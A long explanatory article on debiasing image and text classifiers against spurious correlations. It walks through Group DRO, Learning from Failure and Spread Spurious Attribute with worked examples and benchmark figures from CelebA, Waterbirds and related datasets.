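# Jinwoo Shin's research on spurious correlations and debiasing classifiers

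## What problem do Shin and his co-authors try to solve?

Jinwoo Shin is a professor at KAIST, a research university in South Korea. He received his doctorate in mathematics from MIT in 2010 and turned to machine learning after joining KAIST in 2013, according to KAIST's *Jinwoo Shin* page. Part of his work since then addresses a problem with classifiers, which are programs that sort images or texts into categories. A classifier can pick up a misleading cue in its training data instead of the property it should recognise. Correcting this is called debiasing.

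Most of this work appears in three papers. Junhyun Nam, Hyuntak Cha and colleagues presented *Learning from Failure* (LfF) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Nam, Jaehyung Kim and colleagues presented *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA) at ICLR, also a machine-learning conference, in 2022. Joint first authors Younghyun Kim and Sangwoo Mo, with colleagues, described the Bias-to-Text (B2T) method in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in its final version at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. Shin is the last author of all three papers, a position that in this field usually goes to the head of the research group.

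### Blond hair and gender

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for traits such as blond hair or eyeglasses. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it to test whether classifiers rely on misleading cues. Their classifier predicts whether the person in a photograph is blond. Nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, according to counts in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on the same problem.

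| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

In this example, hair colour is the target attribute, which the classifier should predict. Gender is the bias attribute, a misleading property that correlates with the target. The SSA paper and several others call it the spurious attribute. A group consists of all examples with the same combination of target and bias attributes, so two hair colours and two genders give four groups. The correlation between gender and hair colour is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general.

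A classifier could ignore hair and answer "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man. In the LfF paper, Nam and colleagues call the examples that such an unintended rule classifies correctly bias-aligned, which here are blond women and non-blond men. They call the examples it gets wrong bias-conflicting, which here are blond men and non-blond women.

Bias-conflicting examples are usually rare, but in CelebA the largest group, non-blond women, is bias-conflicting. About 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, so being male strongly predicts not being blond, but being female doesn't predict being blond because only 24% of the women are. According to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), classifiers do learn to use "male" as a sign of "not blond".

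CelebA does not meet the formal definition in the LfF paper, which requires that the bias attribute leave almost no uncertainty about the target. This is written H(y | a_b) ≈ 0, where y is the target, a_b is the bias attribute and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Based on the counts above, knowing a person's gender lowers the uncertainty about hair colour only from about 0.61 to 0.52 bits. Artificial datasets, where researchers set the strength of the correlation, come much closer to the definition.

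The word "spurious" is even looser. In statistics it describes a correlation without a causal link, but Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. In practice, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, generalised to new data, resembled what a human would use, or caused social harm. The LfF paper fits this pattern because it distinguishes decision rules the developer "intended" from those the developer did not.

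### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Take an invented test set of 1,000 photographs with roughly CelebA's proportions, and a classifier that leans partly on gender.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 440 | 418 | 95% |
| Non-blond men | 410 | 410 | 100% |
| Blond women | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| Blond men | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The classifier gets 958 of the 1,000 photographs right, an average accuracy of 95.8%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst (here, blond men), is 40%. If it misclassified every blond man, its average accuracy would still be 95.4%.

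Unbiased accuracy gives every combination of target and bias attribute equal weight. In the example it is the mean of the four percentages, 81.25%. Nam and colleagues use this measure for LfF, along with accuracy on the bias-conflicting combinations alone, which here is the mean of 95% and 40%, or 67.5%. The SSA paper reports worst-group accuracy instead. The difference matters when comparing the two methods, because a method can raise the mean over groups a good deal while accuracy on one group stays much lower.

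Real classifiers behave much like the invented one. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training examples (the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse). The classifier was right on 95.6% of CelebA's test photographs overall. Its accuracy was 99.3% for non-blond men, 95.1% for non-blond women and 89.1% for blond women, but 47.2% for blond men, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

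That last figure warrants some caution because the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point. A gap of two or three points between methods may therefore mean little, though a gap of forty points is much more meaningful.

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on such a cue instead of the feature its developers intended. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trace it to a simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to prefer the one that is easiest to fit. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to signals unrelated to the sums. They add that developers miss the fault because the validation data, used to tune the model, and the test data often contain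 the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut scores well at every stage before it goes into use.

The damage appears under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on later. Suppose the invented classifier is used on a collection where half of the blond people are men. Its accuracy within each group stays the same, but its accuracy on blond people as a whole drops from 87% to 65%, because blond men, whom it often misclassifies, now make up half of the blond photographs instead of a fifteenth. A classifier that relied on hair would be about equally accurate on blond men and blond women, so the new mix would hardly affect it.

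Kim and colleagues draw the same connection in the B2T paper, noting that the ratio of majority to minority examples can vary between settings. They also use "distribution shift" for other changes, such as drawings in place of photographs. Changing the proportions of existing groups cannot produce that kind of shift, and a classifier that is accurate on every known group may still fail under it.

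The stakes are higher in medicine. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study in which a pneumonia-detection model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, and the share of patients with pneumonia also differed between hospitals, so the token helped predict the disease even though it had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

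### Six test datasets

Experiments on LfF, SSA and B2T draw repeatedly on the same few datasets. In the first two below, researchers control the correlation completely.

- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in colour, with each digit paired with one of ten colours in 95% to 99.5% of the training images; the digit is the target and the colour the bias attribute.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind paired with one type of image corruption such as fog or blur, and the classifier has to name the object.
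- CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the bias attribute, has 162,770 training images.
- Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land; only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, while words such as "never" and "nothing" serve as a misleading sign of contradiction.
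- CivilComments contains online comments that a classifier has to sort into toxic and non-toxic, where the mention of a religion, race, gender or other identity correlates with toxicity.

Unbiased accuracy is a severe test on the first two datasets. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 combinations, only ten of which are bias-aligned, so a classifier that used only colour would score 10%.

### Group DRO and the price of labels

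Standard training neglects small groups for an arithmetical reason. Write n for the number of training examples, n_g for the number in group g, and L_g for the average loss within that group. Standard training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example with input x and label y. Each group counts in proportion to its size, and blond men in CelebA have a weight of less than 0.01.

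Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the weighted sum with a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues minimise

$$\max_{g}\; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

They derive this formula from distribution shift by asking for the model with the lowest loss under the worst possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss. The worst mixture is therefore the worst group by itself.

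Standard training and group DRO can favor different networks. For example, a change to the network might cut the loss on blond men from 1.8 to 0.9 and add 0.05 to the loss of every other group, all of which start below 0.3. If blond men make up 1% of the data, their improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.009, while the other groups raise it by about 0.05. The change is therefore worse under standard training, which minimizes the average loss, but better under group DRO, because it halves the highest group loss.

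The formula alone did not solve the problem, because large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Once the loss is close to zero on every training example, the average loss and the highest group loss are both close to zero too. In the first CelebA experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO and standard training reached the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. The methods gave different results only when the researchers kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group, compared with 25.0% for standard training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%.

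That is a large gain for a small loss, which makes Group DRO the natural standard for judging other methods. But training with it requires group labels. Someone has to record the bias attribute as well as the target for every training example, although the finished classifier does not need group labels to make predictions. CelebA came with these labels because paid adult participants had already annotated all 40 traits, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). New datasets seldom have them. Liu and colleagues point out that, for toxic comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

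Group labels require knowledge as well as time and money. Nam and colleagues argue in the SSA paper that they probably cost more than ordinary labels, because the annotator must clearly understand both the target and the misleading cue. Someone must first discover that cue. Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods on scarce and heavily skewed data, and concluded that dependence on group labels hinders many of these methods in practice and that manual annotation is often infeasible.

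Adding group labels to only part of the data saves work, but it can lose most of the benefit of having them. In a CelebA experiment in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, complete group labels let Group DRO reach 80% accuracy on blond men, but with partial labels it did about as well as standard training, which reached 45%.

Imperfect labels look more promising. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without the gender label, instead giving Group DRO a related label, whether the person wears lipstick, along with labels for four irrelevant traits. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true gender label and 37.8% with standard training. The experiment saved no annotation work, because every training image still had a lipstick label. But it suggests that a rough guess at each example's group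 may be enough, and another model might supply that guess.

LfF trains without any group labels, SSA starts from a small labelled set, and B2T searches image captions for the name of the cue. All three aim to avoid as much labelling as possible without losing the accuracy that labels provide.

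## How does Learning from Failure use a biased network to train a better one?

LfF builds on two findings by Nam and colleagues about ordinary training. A spurious correlation harms a classifier only when the misleading cue is easier to learn than the target. When it is, the network fits the bias-aligned examples early in training and the bias-conflicting ones later.

### When a spurious correlation does harm

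To see which correlations do harm, Learning from Failure trained classifiers on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% of the images bias-aligned, and on versions with no correlation. It then swapped the target and the misleading cue, for example by having the classifier name the colour instead of the digit. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Dataset | Target | Bias attribute | Trained without the correlation | Trained with it |
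|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 100.00% | 99.97% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |

Digits and colours correlate equally strongly in both Colored MNIST rows, but the classifier's accuracy drops 46 points when it predicts the digit and hardly at all when it predicts the colour. Nam and colleagues call a correlation malignant if it lowers unbiased accuracy and benign if it does not.

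Learning from Failure explains its results by saying that colour is easier to learn than shape, but it has no separate measure of ease. The closest it has is an experiment with four strengths of image corruption. As the corruption got stronger, and so easier to spot, the unbiased accuracy of standard training fell from 35.37% to 22.72%. That fits the explanation, although stronger corruption also hides more of the object, which would lower accuracy even without a spurious correlation. On Colored MNIST, changing how much each colour could vary changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

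The training loss shows the order of learning. When colour was the misleading cue, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly dropped to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images first rose, presumably because a network that relies on colour grows more confident in its wrong answers. It began to fall only after the loss on bias-aligned images was near zero. When the roles were reversed, the two curves were nearly indistinguishable. Nam and colleagues liken this to Arpit and colleagues' earlier finding that networks learn common patterns in correctly labelled data before they memorise examples with random labels.

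### Training the biased network

LfF uses this difference in timing to find the bias-conflicting examples without group labels. It trains two networks side by side, a biased one and a debiased one, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples with their target labels.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already predicts well.
3. Compare the two networks' losses on each example and turn the comparison into a weight.
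4. Update the debiased network, counting each example according to its weight.

Ordinary classifiers minimise the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The biased network instead minimises the generalised cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

For small q, p^q is close to 1 + q log p, so as q goes to 0 the formula turns into the ordinary −log p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The effect on training is clearest in the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each example moves the network's parameters θ:

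$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Each example thus keeps a fraction p^q of its ordinary gradient. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7, so an example with p = 0.9 keeps about 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps about 20%.

A badly predicted example still pulls harder on the network than a well-predicted one, but the gap is smaller than under ordinary cross-entropy. There, the pull on the score for the correct label is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the well-predicted example and 0.9 for the badly predicted one. Multiplying by p^q changes these to 0.09 and 0.18, so the ratio falls from nine to two. If the badly predicted example's probability sinks to 0.01, its pull drops to 0.04. With 99 bias-aligned examples for every bias-conflicting one, the combined pull of the majority is much larger, and the more the network relies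 on the cue, the less the exceptions can correct it.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) designed this loss for a different problem, described in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They wanted mislabelled examples to have less influence on training. Cross-entropy gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. Setting q = 1 makes the loss resist such errors, but learning can be very slow. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it reached 38.29% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. They chose an intermediate q as a compromise, and Nam and colleagues took the value 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu's paper without tuning it.

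### Weighting the examples for the debiased network

The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies the loss on each example x by

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)+\mathrm{CE}_D(x)},$$

where CE_B is the biased network's loss on that example and CE_D the debiased network's. Nam and colleagues call this the relative difficulty score.

Suppose nearly all the zeros in the training data are red. On a rare blue zero, the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 10%, a loss of 2.3, while the debiased network gives it 50%, a loss of 0.7. The weight is 2.3/(2.3 + 0.7), or 0.77. On a red zero, the biased network has a loss of 0.02 and the debiased network has a loss of 0.5, so the weight is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or 0.04. The blue zero therefore counts about twenty times as much as the red one.

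At the start of training, the two networks do about equally badly on every example, so all weights are near 0.5. The weights spread out as the biased network fits the red zeros. When the debiased network later learns the blue zero, its loss there shrinks and the weight approaches 1. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the example's contribution still shrinks, because the weight multiplies a loss that is going to zero, so the network doesn't fixate on examples it has already learned. In practice the weights also fluctuate from one update to the next, and Nam and colleagues steady them by using a running average of each loss.

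A twentyfold difference in weight may not be enough. If 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned, there are 199 of them for each exception, and with the weights above, those 199 together would still outweigh the exception by about ten to one. To balance the two groups, the biased network's loss on a red zero would have to fall to about 0.002, giving a weight of 0.004. LfF therefore depends heavily on how strongly the biased network favors bias-aligned images.

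An ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method, supports this. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss, LfF's unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images was 49.90%, compared with 74.01% for the full method and 50.34% for standard training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 25.15%, 41.37% and 22.72%. A network trained with cross-entropy partly learns the digit as well as the colour and classifies nearly half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, so its loss on them is too low to distinguish them from the others. The network trained with the generalised loss did little better than guessing on those images.

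Even LfF's biased network is not always fully biased. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) tested it on face photographs in which age was the target and gender the misleading cue. The test images were all bias-conflicting, so a network that relied only on gender would have got nearly every one wrong, but LfF's biased network got 55.84% right. Removing most of the suspected bias-conflicting examples from the biased network's training data raised the debiased network's accuracy from 69.24% to 75.08%. This supports the reasoning behind LfF, but it also shows that the generalised loss only partly succeeds in making the first network biased.

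### Results on digits, objects and faces

Nam and colleagues varied the share of bias-aligned training images and compared LfF with standard training and with Group DRO, which uses the group labels. The figures are unbiased accuracies averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned | Standard training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
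| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

The gains over standard training are large throughout, and biggest on Colored MNIST when exceptions to the correlation are rarest. But LfF still leaves much of the lost accuracy unrecovered. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% bias-aligned images, it reached about 40% accuracy, compared with the 80% a network achieved on data without the correlation.

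Learning from Failure surprisingly beat Group DRO without using group labels, but this was a hard setting for Group DRO. At the 99.5% level, Colored MNIST has only about 300 bias-conflicting images spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour, or three or four per group, and a network can memorise groups that small. Group DRO also needs early stopping or a similar safeguard, and Nam and colleagues mention none. On a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which uses blur and noise instead of effects such as snow and fog, the two methods tied at the 99.5% level.

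LfF's gains on bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST came with lower accuracy on bias-aligned ones. At the 99.5% level, LfF scored 63.49% on bias-conflicting images and 63.39% overall. Since a tenth of the unbiased test set is bias-aligned, its accuracy on those images must have been about 62%, whereas standard training gets practically all of them right. One would expect this of a network that no longer uses colour and has not fully learned the digits. On data that resembled the training data, LfF would therefore do far worse than the ordinary classifier.

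LfF makes almost no such trade-off on CelebA. With hair colour as the target, it raised unbiased accuracy from 70.25% to 84.24%, close to Group DRO's 85.43%. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups rose from 52.52% to 81.24%, compared with 83.40% for Group DRO. The averages imply that accuracy on the bias-aligned groups fell by less than one point. These results are from CelebA's official validation images, not its test images, and Nam and colleagues give no separate figure for blond men.

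In a harder version of the task, the target was heavy make-up and the cue was again gender. LfF's unbiased accuracy was 66.20%, compared with 62.00% for standard training and 64.88% for Group DRO. But Group DRO did better on the bias-conflicting groups, with 50.24% accuracy to LfF's 45.48%. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to Group DRO's focus on the worst group.

### Earlier methods that used a biased model

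By 2020, earlier methods had already trained one model against a deliberately biased one. They created the bias by restricting the information the biased model could use, so their designers had to know what kind of cue to expect.

In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) worked on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, so a model can answer "yellow" when asked a banana's colour without looking at the picture. During training, they added a branch that received only the question, and used its answers to alter the main model's predictions before computing the loss. In their example, this reduced the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and increased it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learned more from the green banana. On a test set whose mix of answers differed from the training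 set's, accuracy rose from 38.46% to 47.11%.

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReBias, a method that deals with cues such as texture. Its biased network processes only small patches of an image, enough to recognise fur but not the outline of an animal. ReBias then trains the main network so that its outputs are as statistically independent as possible of the biased network's. For video, the biased network analyses still frames, so it cannot learn movement. ReBias needs no labels for individual textures or scenes, but someone still has to decide that texture or scenery is the problem and choose a suitably limited network.

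LfF's biased network has the same structure as the debiased one and receives the same images. Only the loss makes it biased, so the developer need not know whether the cue is colour, texture or gender. According to Nam and colleagues, the developer need only judge whether the bias in the data is of the kind that networks learn first. In the meta-review of their paper, NeurIPS reviewers credited it with the first successful unsupervised method for correcting such biases. The method is unsupervised in that it needs no labels for the bias attribute, but it still needs ordinary target labels.

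LfF's results depend on both the biased network and the weighting formula. Nam and colleagues replaced the formula with RUBi's way of altering the predictions and kept the rest of LfF. On Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images, unbiased accuracy was 52.41%, barely higher than with standard training.

### A dataset of actions and places

Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are artificial, so Nam and colleagues built a dataset of real photographs called Biased Action Recognition, or BAR. They chose six actions that usually take place in distinctive surroundings: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and pole vaulting against the sky. They collected pictures from two existing datasets and Google Image Search, and paid online workers to judge whether each showed the action in its typical place. The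 1,941 typical pictures became the training set, and 654 atypical ones became the test set.

Standard training reached 51.85% on the test set, ReBias 59.74% and LfF 62.98%. LfF beat standard training on all six actions, but the figures for single actions are unreliable because some actions have few test images (fishing has 42). ReBias beat LfF on diving, 51.57% to 34.59%, perhaps because an underwater scene is mostly colour and texture, the cues ReBias targets.

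Nam and colleagues write that LfF assumes the training data contain some bias-conflicting examples for the debiased network to focus on, yet they filled BAR's training set with typical pairs and put the exceptions in the test set. Lee and colleagues state that the original training set has no bias-conflicting examples. Nam and colleagues suggest that LfF helped by shifting attention to relatively hard training images. That is plausible, since an image in which a climber fills most of the frame shows less rock for the network to rely on, but the digit experiments demonstrate a different mechanism. When Lee and colleagues made a version of BAR with 14 bias-conflicting training images, LfF did no better than standard training (70.16% against 70.55%).

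### What LfF assumes

LfF's main assumption is that the misleading cue is easier to learn than the target. Mucsányi and colleagues say this is only sometimes true. If colour were the target and the digit the cue, the biased network would learn colour first, and LfF would steer the debiased network away from the property it should learn. The algorithm cannot detect this problem, because which property counts as a bias depends on what people want the classifier to do.

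LfF also needs reliable target labels, because the biased network can have a high loss on mislabelled images as well as bias-conflicting ones. Suppose someone has labelled a red zero as a four. The biased network relies on colour, so it might give "four" a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6. If the debiased network's loss is also 4.6, the weight is 0.5, over ten times that of the correctly labelled red zero in the earlier example. If the debiased network starts to memorise the wrong label, its loss will fall and the weight will rise towards 1. In a dataset where 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting and 2% are mislabelled, most of the heavily weighted examples could be mislabelled.

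Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found this overlap between the weights of mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples, and with enough wrong labels LfF performed worse than standard training. A test in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) isolated the problem by keeping every digit in its assigned colour, so that the only exceptions were mislabelled images. LfF's training collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover. Generalised cross-entropy was meant to make a network ignore wrong labels, but LfF directs its debiased network to the examples the biased one has ignored.

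To keep mislabeled examples from getting high weights, Ahn and Yun weight each example by how uncertain the biased network is about the image, without using the label. A mislabeled red zero gets a low weight because the network is as certain about it as about any other red zero.

In the paper's broader-impact statement, Nam and colleagues argue that methods aimed at one known bias, such as gender or race, will miss biases that nobody has looked for. They recommend relying on the general behaviour of networks instead, and suggest that people could discover unknown biases by inspecting the examples that are hard for a model. As an example of the harm, they cite camera software trained on Caucasian faces that too often labelled Asian people as blinking.

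The paper also concedes that it can be difficult to assess how far LfF reduces such risks unless someone has identified the bias. All its accuracy figures required knowing the misleading cue, in order to balance the colours, average over men and women, or have workers check the scenery. A developer who used LfF because the cue was unknown could not calculate these figures.

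## What can a few labels, or a few words, add?

LfF does not train on group labels, but researchers who compare methods like it still use some to tune the settings, which strongly affect worst-group accuracy. They usually try several settings and keep whichever does best on a small validation set with group labels. In the SSA paper, Nam and colleagues ask what those labels could achieve if a network also trained on them.

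Their method first trains a network to predict the bias attribute and applies it to every training example. It then runs group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, using these predictions in place of real group labels.

### Spreading the labels

SSA starts from a large training set with only target labels and a small set that also has group labels. In the experiments, the small set is each dataset's validation split. Half of it trains the predictor, and the other half checks it. On CelebA, the predictor has to recognise gender. Every photograph already has a hair-colour label, so the predicted gender is enough to place it in a group.

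The predictor also learns from unlabelled images, by treating its own confident guesses as labels. Its training loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\ell_{\text{sup}}=\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\,|\,x),a),\qquad \ell_{\text{unsup}}=\mathbf{1}\{\max_{a}\hat p(a\,|\,x)\ge\tau\}\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\,|\,x),\hat a(x)).$$

The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled examples. In the right-hand term, p̂(a | x) is the network's predicted probability of attribute a for image x, â(x) is the most probable attribute, and τ is a confidence threshold. The factor **1**{…} equals 1 if the confidence reaches τ and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.95, a photograph that the network classifies as female with 97% confidence counts as if a person had labelled it "female". A photograph classified with 80% confidence has no effect on training until the confidence reaches 95%.

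A single threshold works against small groups. The network sees far more non-blond women than blond men, so it becomes confident about them sooner, adds more of them to its training and becomes more confident still. SSA therefore gives each group its own threshold. It fixes the threshold at 0.95 for the group with the fewest labelled examples, and for every other group g it picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

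$$|L_g|+|U_g(\tau_g)|\;\le\;|L_m|+|U_m(0.95)|.$$

Here L_g contains the labelled training examples in group g, U_g(τ) contains the unlabelled examples that the network assigns to g with confidence of at least τ, and m is the smallest group. The predictor thus trains on roughly equal numbers of examples from every group.

Nam and colleagues show the effect on CelebA using only 5% of the validation labels. This subset included eight labelled images of blond men, and they used four to train the predictor and four to check it.

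| Unlabelled photographs | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Share of blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available (true groups) | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 | 0.83% |
| Used with one threshold (predicted groups) | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 | 0.68% |
| Used with separate thresholds (predicted groups) | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 | 29.5% |

With one threshold, the share of blond men fell below its true level. The predictor also labelled 15,344 photographs as blond women when only 15,240 existed, so it must have labelled at least 104 blond men as women with high confidence. Separate thresholds raised the share of blond men to 29.5%, mainly by leaving examples out. At this stage the predictor was using about 2,400 pseudo-labelled photographs instead of about 105,000.

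A network that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes. To limit this, SSA divides the unlabelled training set into three parts and trains three predictors. Each learns from two of the parts plus the labelled examples, and labels only the remaining part. With 10% of CelebA's validation labels, this raised the accuracy of the gender predictions for blond men from 76.3% to 83.6%, but it made little difference on Waterbirds.

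The final pseudo-labels cover every training example, including those the predictor is unsure about, so Group DRO can use the whole training set.

### Why rough labels can be enough

Separate thresholds helped the predictor most on blond men, its weakest group. With 5% of the validation labels, it got the gender right for 75.7% of them, compared with 67.8% with a single threshold and 68.7% with no pseudo-labels. But its accuracy on non-blond women fell to 83.3%, from 92.2% with a single threshold.

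These labels are less accurate than they look. The predictor labelled 7.3% of blond women as men, and blond women outnumber blond men by more than sixteen to one. Over the full training set, those rates would give about 1,670 blond women wrongly labelled as men and about 1,050 blond men labelled correctly, so most of the "blond men" given to Group DRO would be women.

Even so, men would make up about 39% of that group, compared with 6% of all blond photographs. When Group DRO concentrates on the group, it still gives real blond men far more weight than standard training does. Sagawa and colleagues' earlier experiment, which replaced gender labels with lipstick labels, is consistent with this.

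### How close SSA comes to full labels

The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Nam and colleagues ran SSA and Group DRO three times each and took the figures for standard training from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Validation set, for tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
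| SSA | 5% of validation set | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| SSA | Validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

On CelebA, 5% of the validation set is 993 photographs, about 0.6% of the size of the training set. On Waterbirds with 10% of the labels, SSA reached 88.9% using a predictor trained on 58 labelled pictures, six of them from the smallest group. Just Train Twice, which uses the labels only for tuning, fell from 86.7% with the whole Waterbirds validation set to 76.0% with 5% of it.

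Like Group DRO, SSA loses some average accuracy compared with standard training. It averaged 92.8% rather than 95.6% on CelebA, and 88.2% rather than 92.6% on CivilComments.

The 5% results may make a new project look easier than it would be. For the Group DRO phase on the two image datasets, Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and regularisation strength from Liu and colleagues, who had tuned their method on group-labelled validation data. Someone starting from scratch with eight labelled photographs of blond men would have to choose settings when a single photograph changes the measured accuracy for that group by 12.5 percentage points.

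How well SSA matches full labels also depends on which Group DRO results it is compared with. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists Group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) still uses the Waterbirds and CelebA figures as reference points. Against the 2022 figures, SSA is 2.4 points behind on Waterbirds, 1.1 behind on MultiNLI and level on CivilComments. It is 0.9 points ahead on CelebA, a difference of fewer than two of the 180 blond men in the test set. SSA still comes close to Group DRO with far fewer labels, but on Waterbirds it matches full labels only in the SSA paper's own runs.

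The pseudo-labels can also be used with methods other than Group DRO. Nam and colleagues used them with a contrastive method, which trains a network to give similar internal representations to examples that share a target but differ in the bias attribute. With the pseudo-labels, worst-group accuracy was 89.2% on Waterbirds and 87.6% on CelebA, compared with 90.0% and 87.4% with true labels.

SSA can spread labels to existing examples, but it cannot supply missing ones. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, listed SSA as the best existing method on Waterbirds and CelebA. They then cut the Waterbirds training set to 100 pictures, with only one in the smallest group. With so little training data, SSA's worst-group accuracy was 17.6 points below that of CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, but it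 had the advantage of prior training on a huge collection of captioned images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses the same validation labels without any pseudo-labels. DFR takes an ordinary classifier and replaces its last layer, which combines the features that the rest of the network has extracted from an image into a score for each class. It trains the new layer on a small set with equally sized groups, made up of every validation example from the smallest group and the same number drawn from each of the others.

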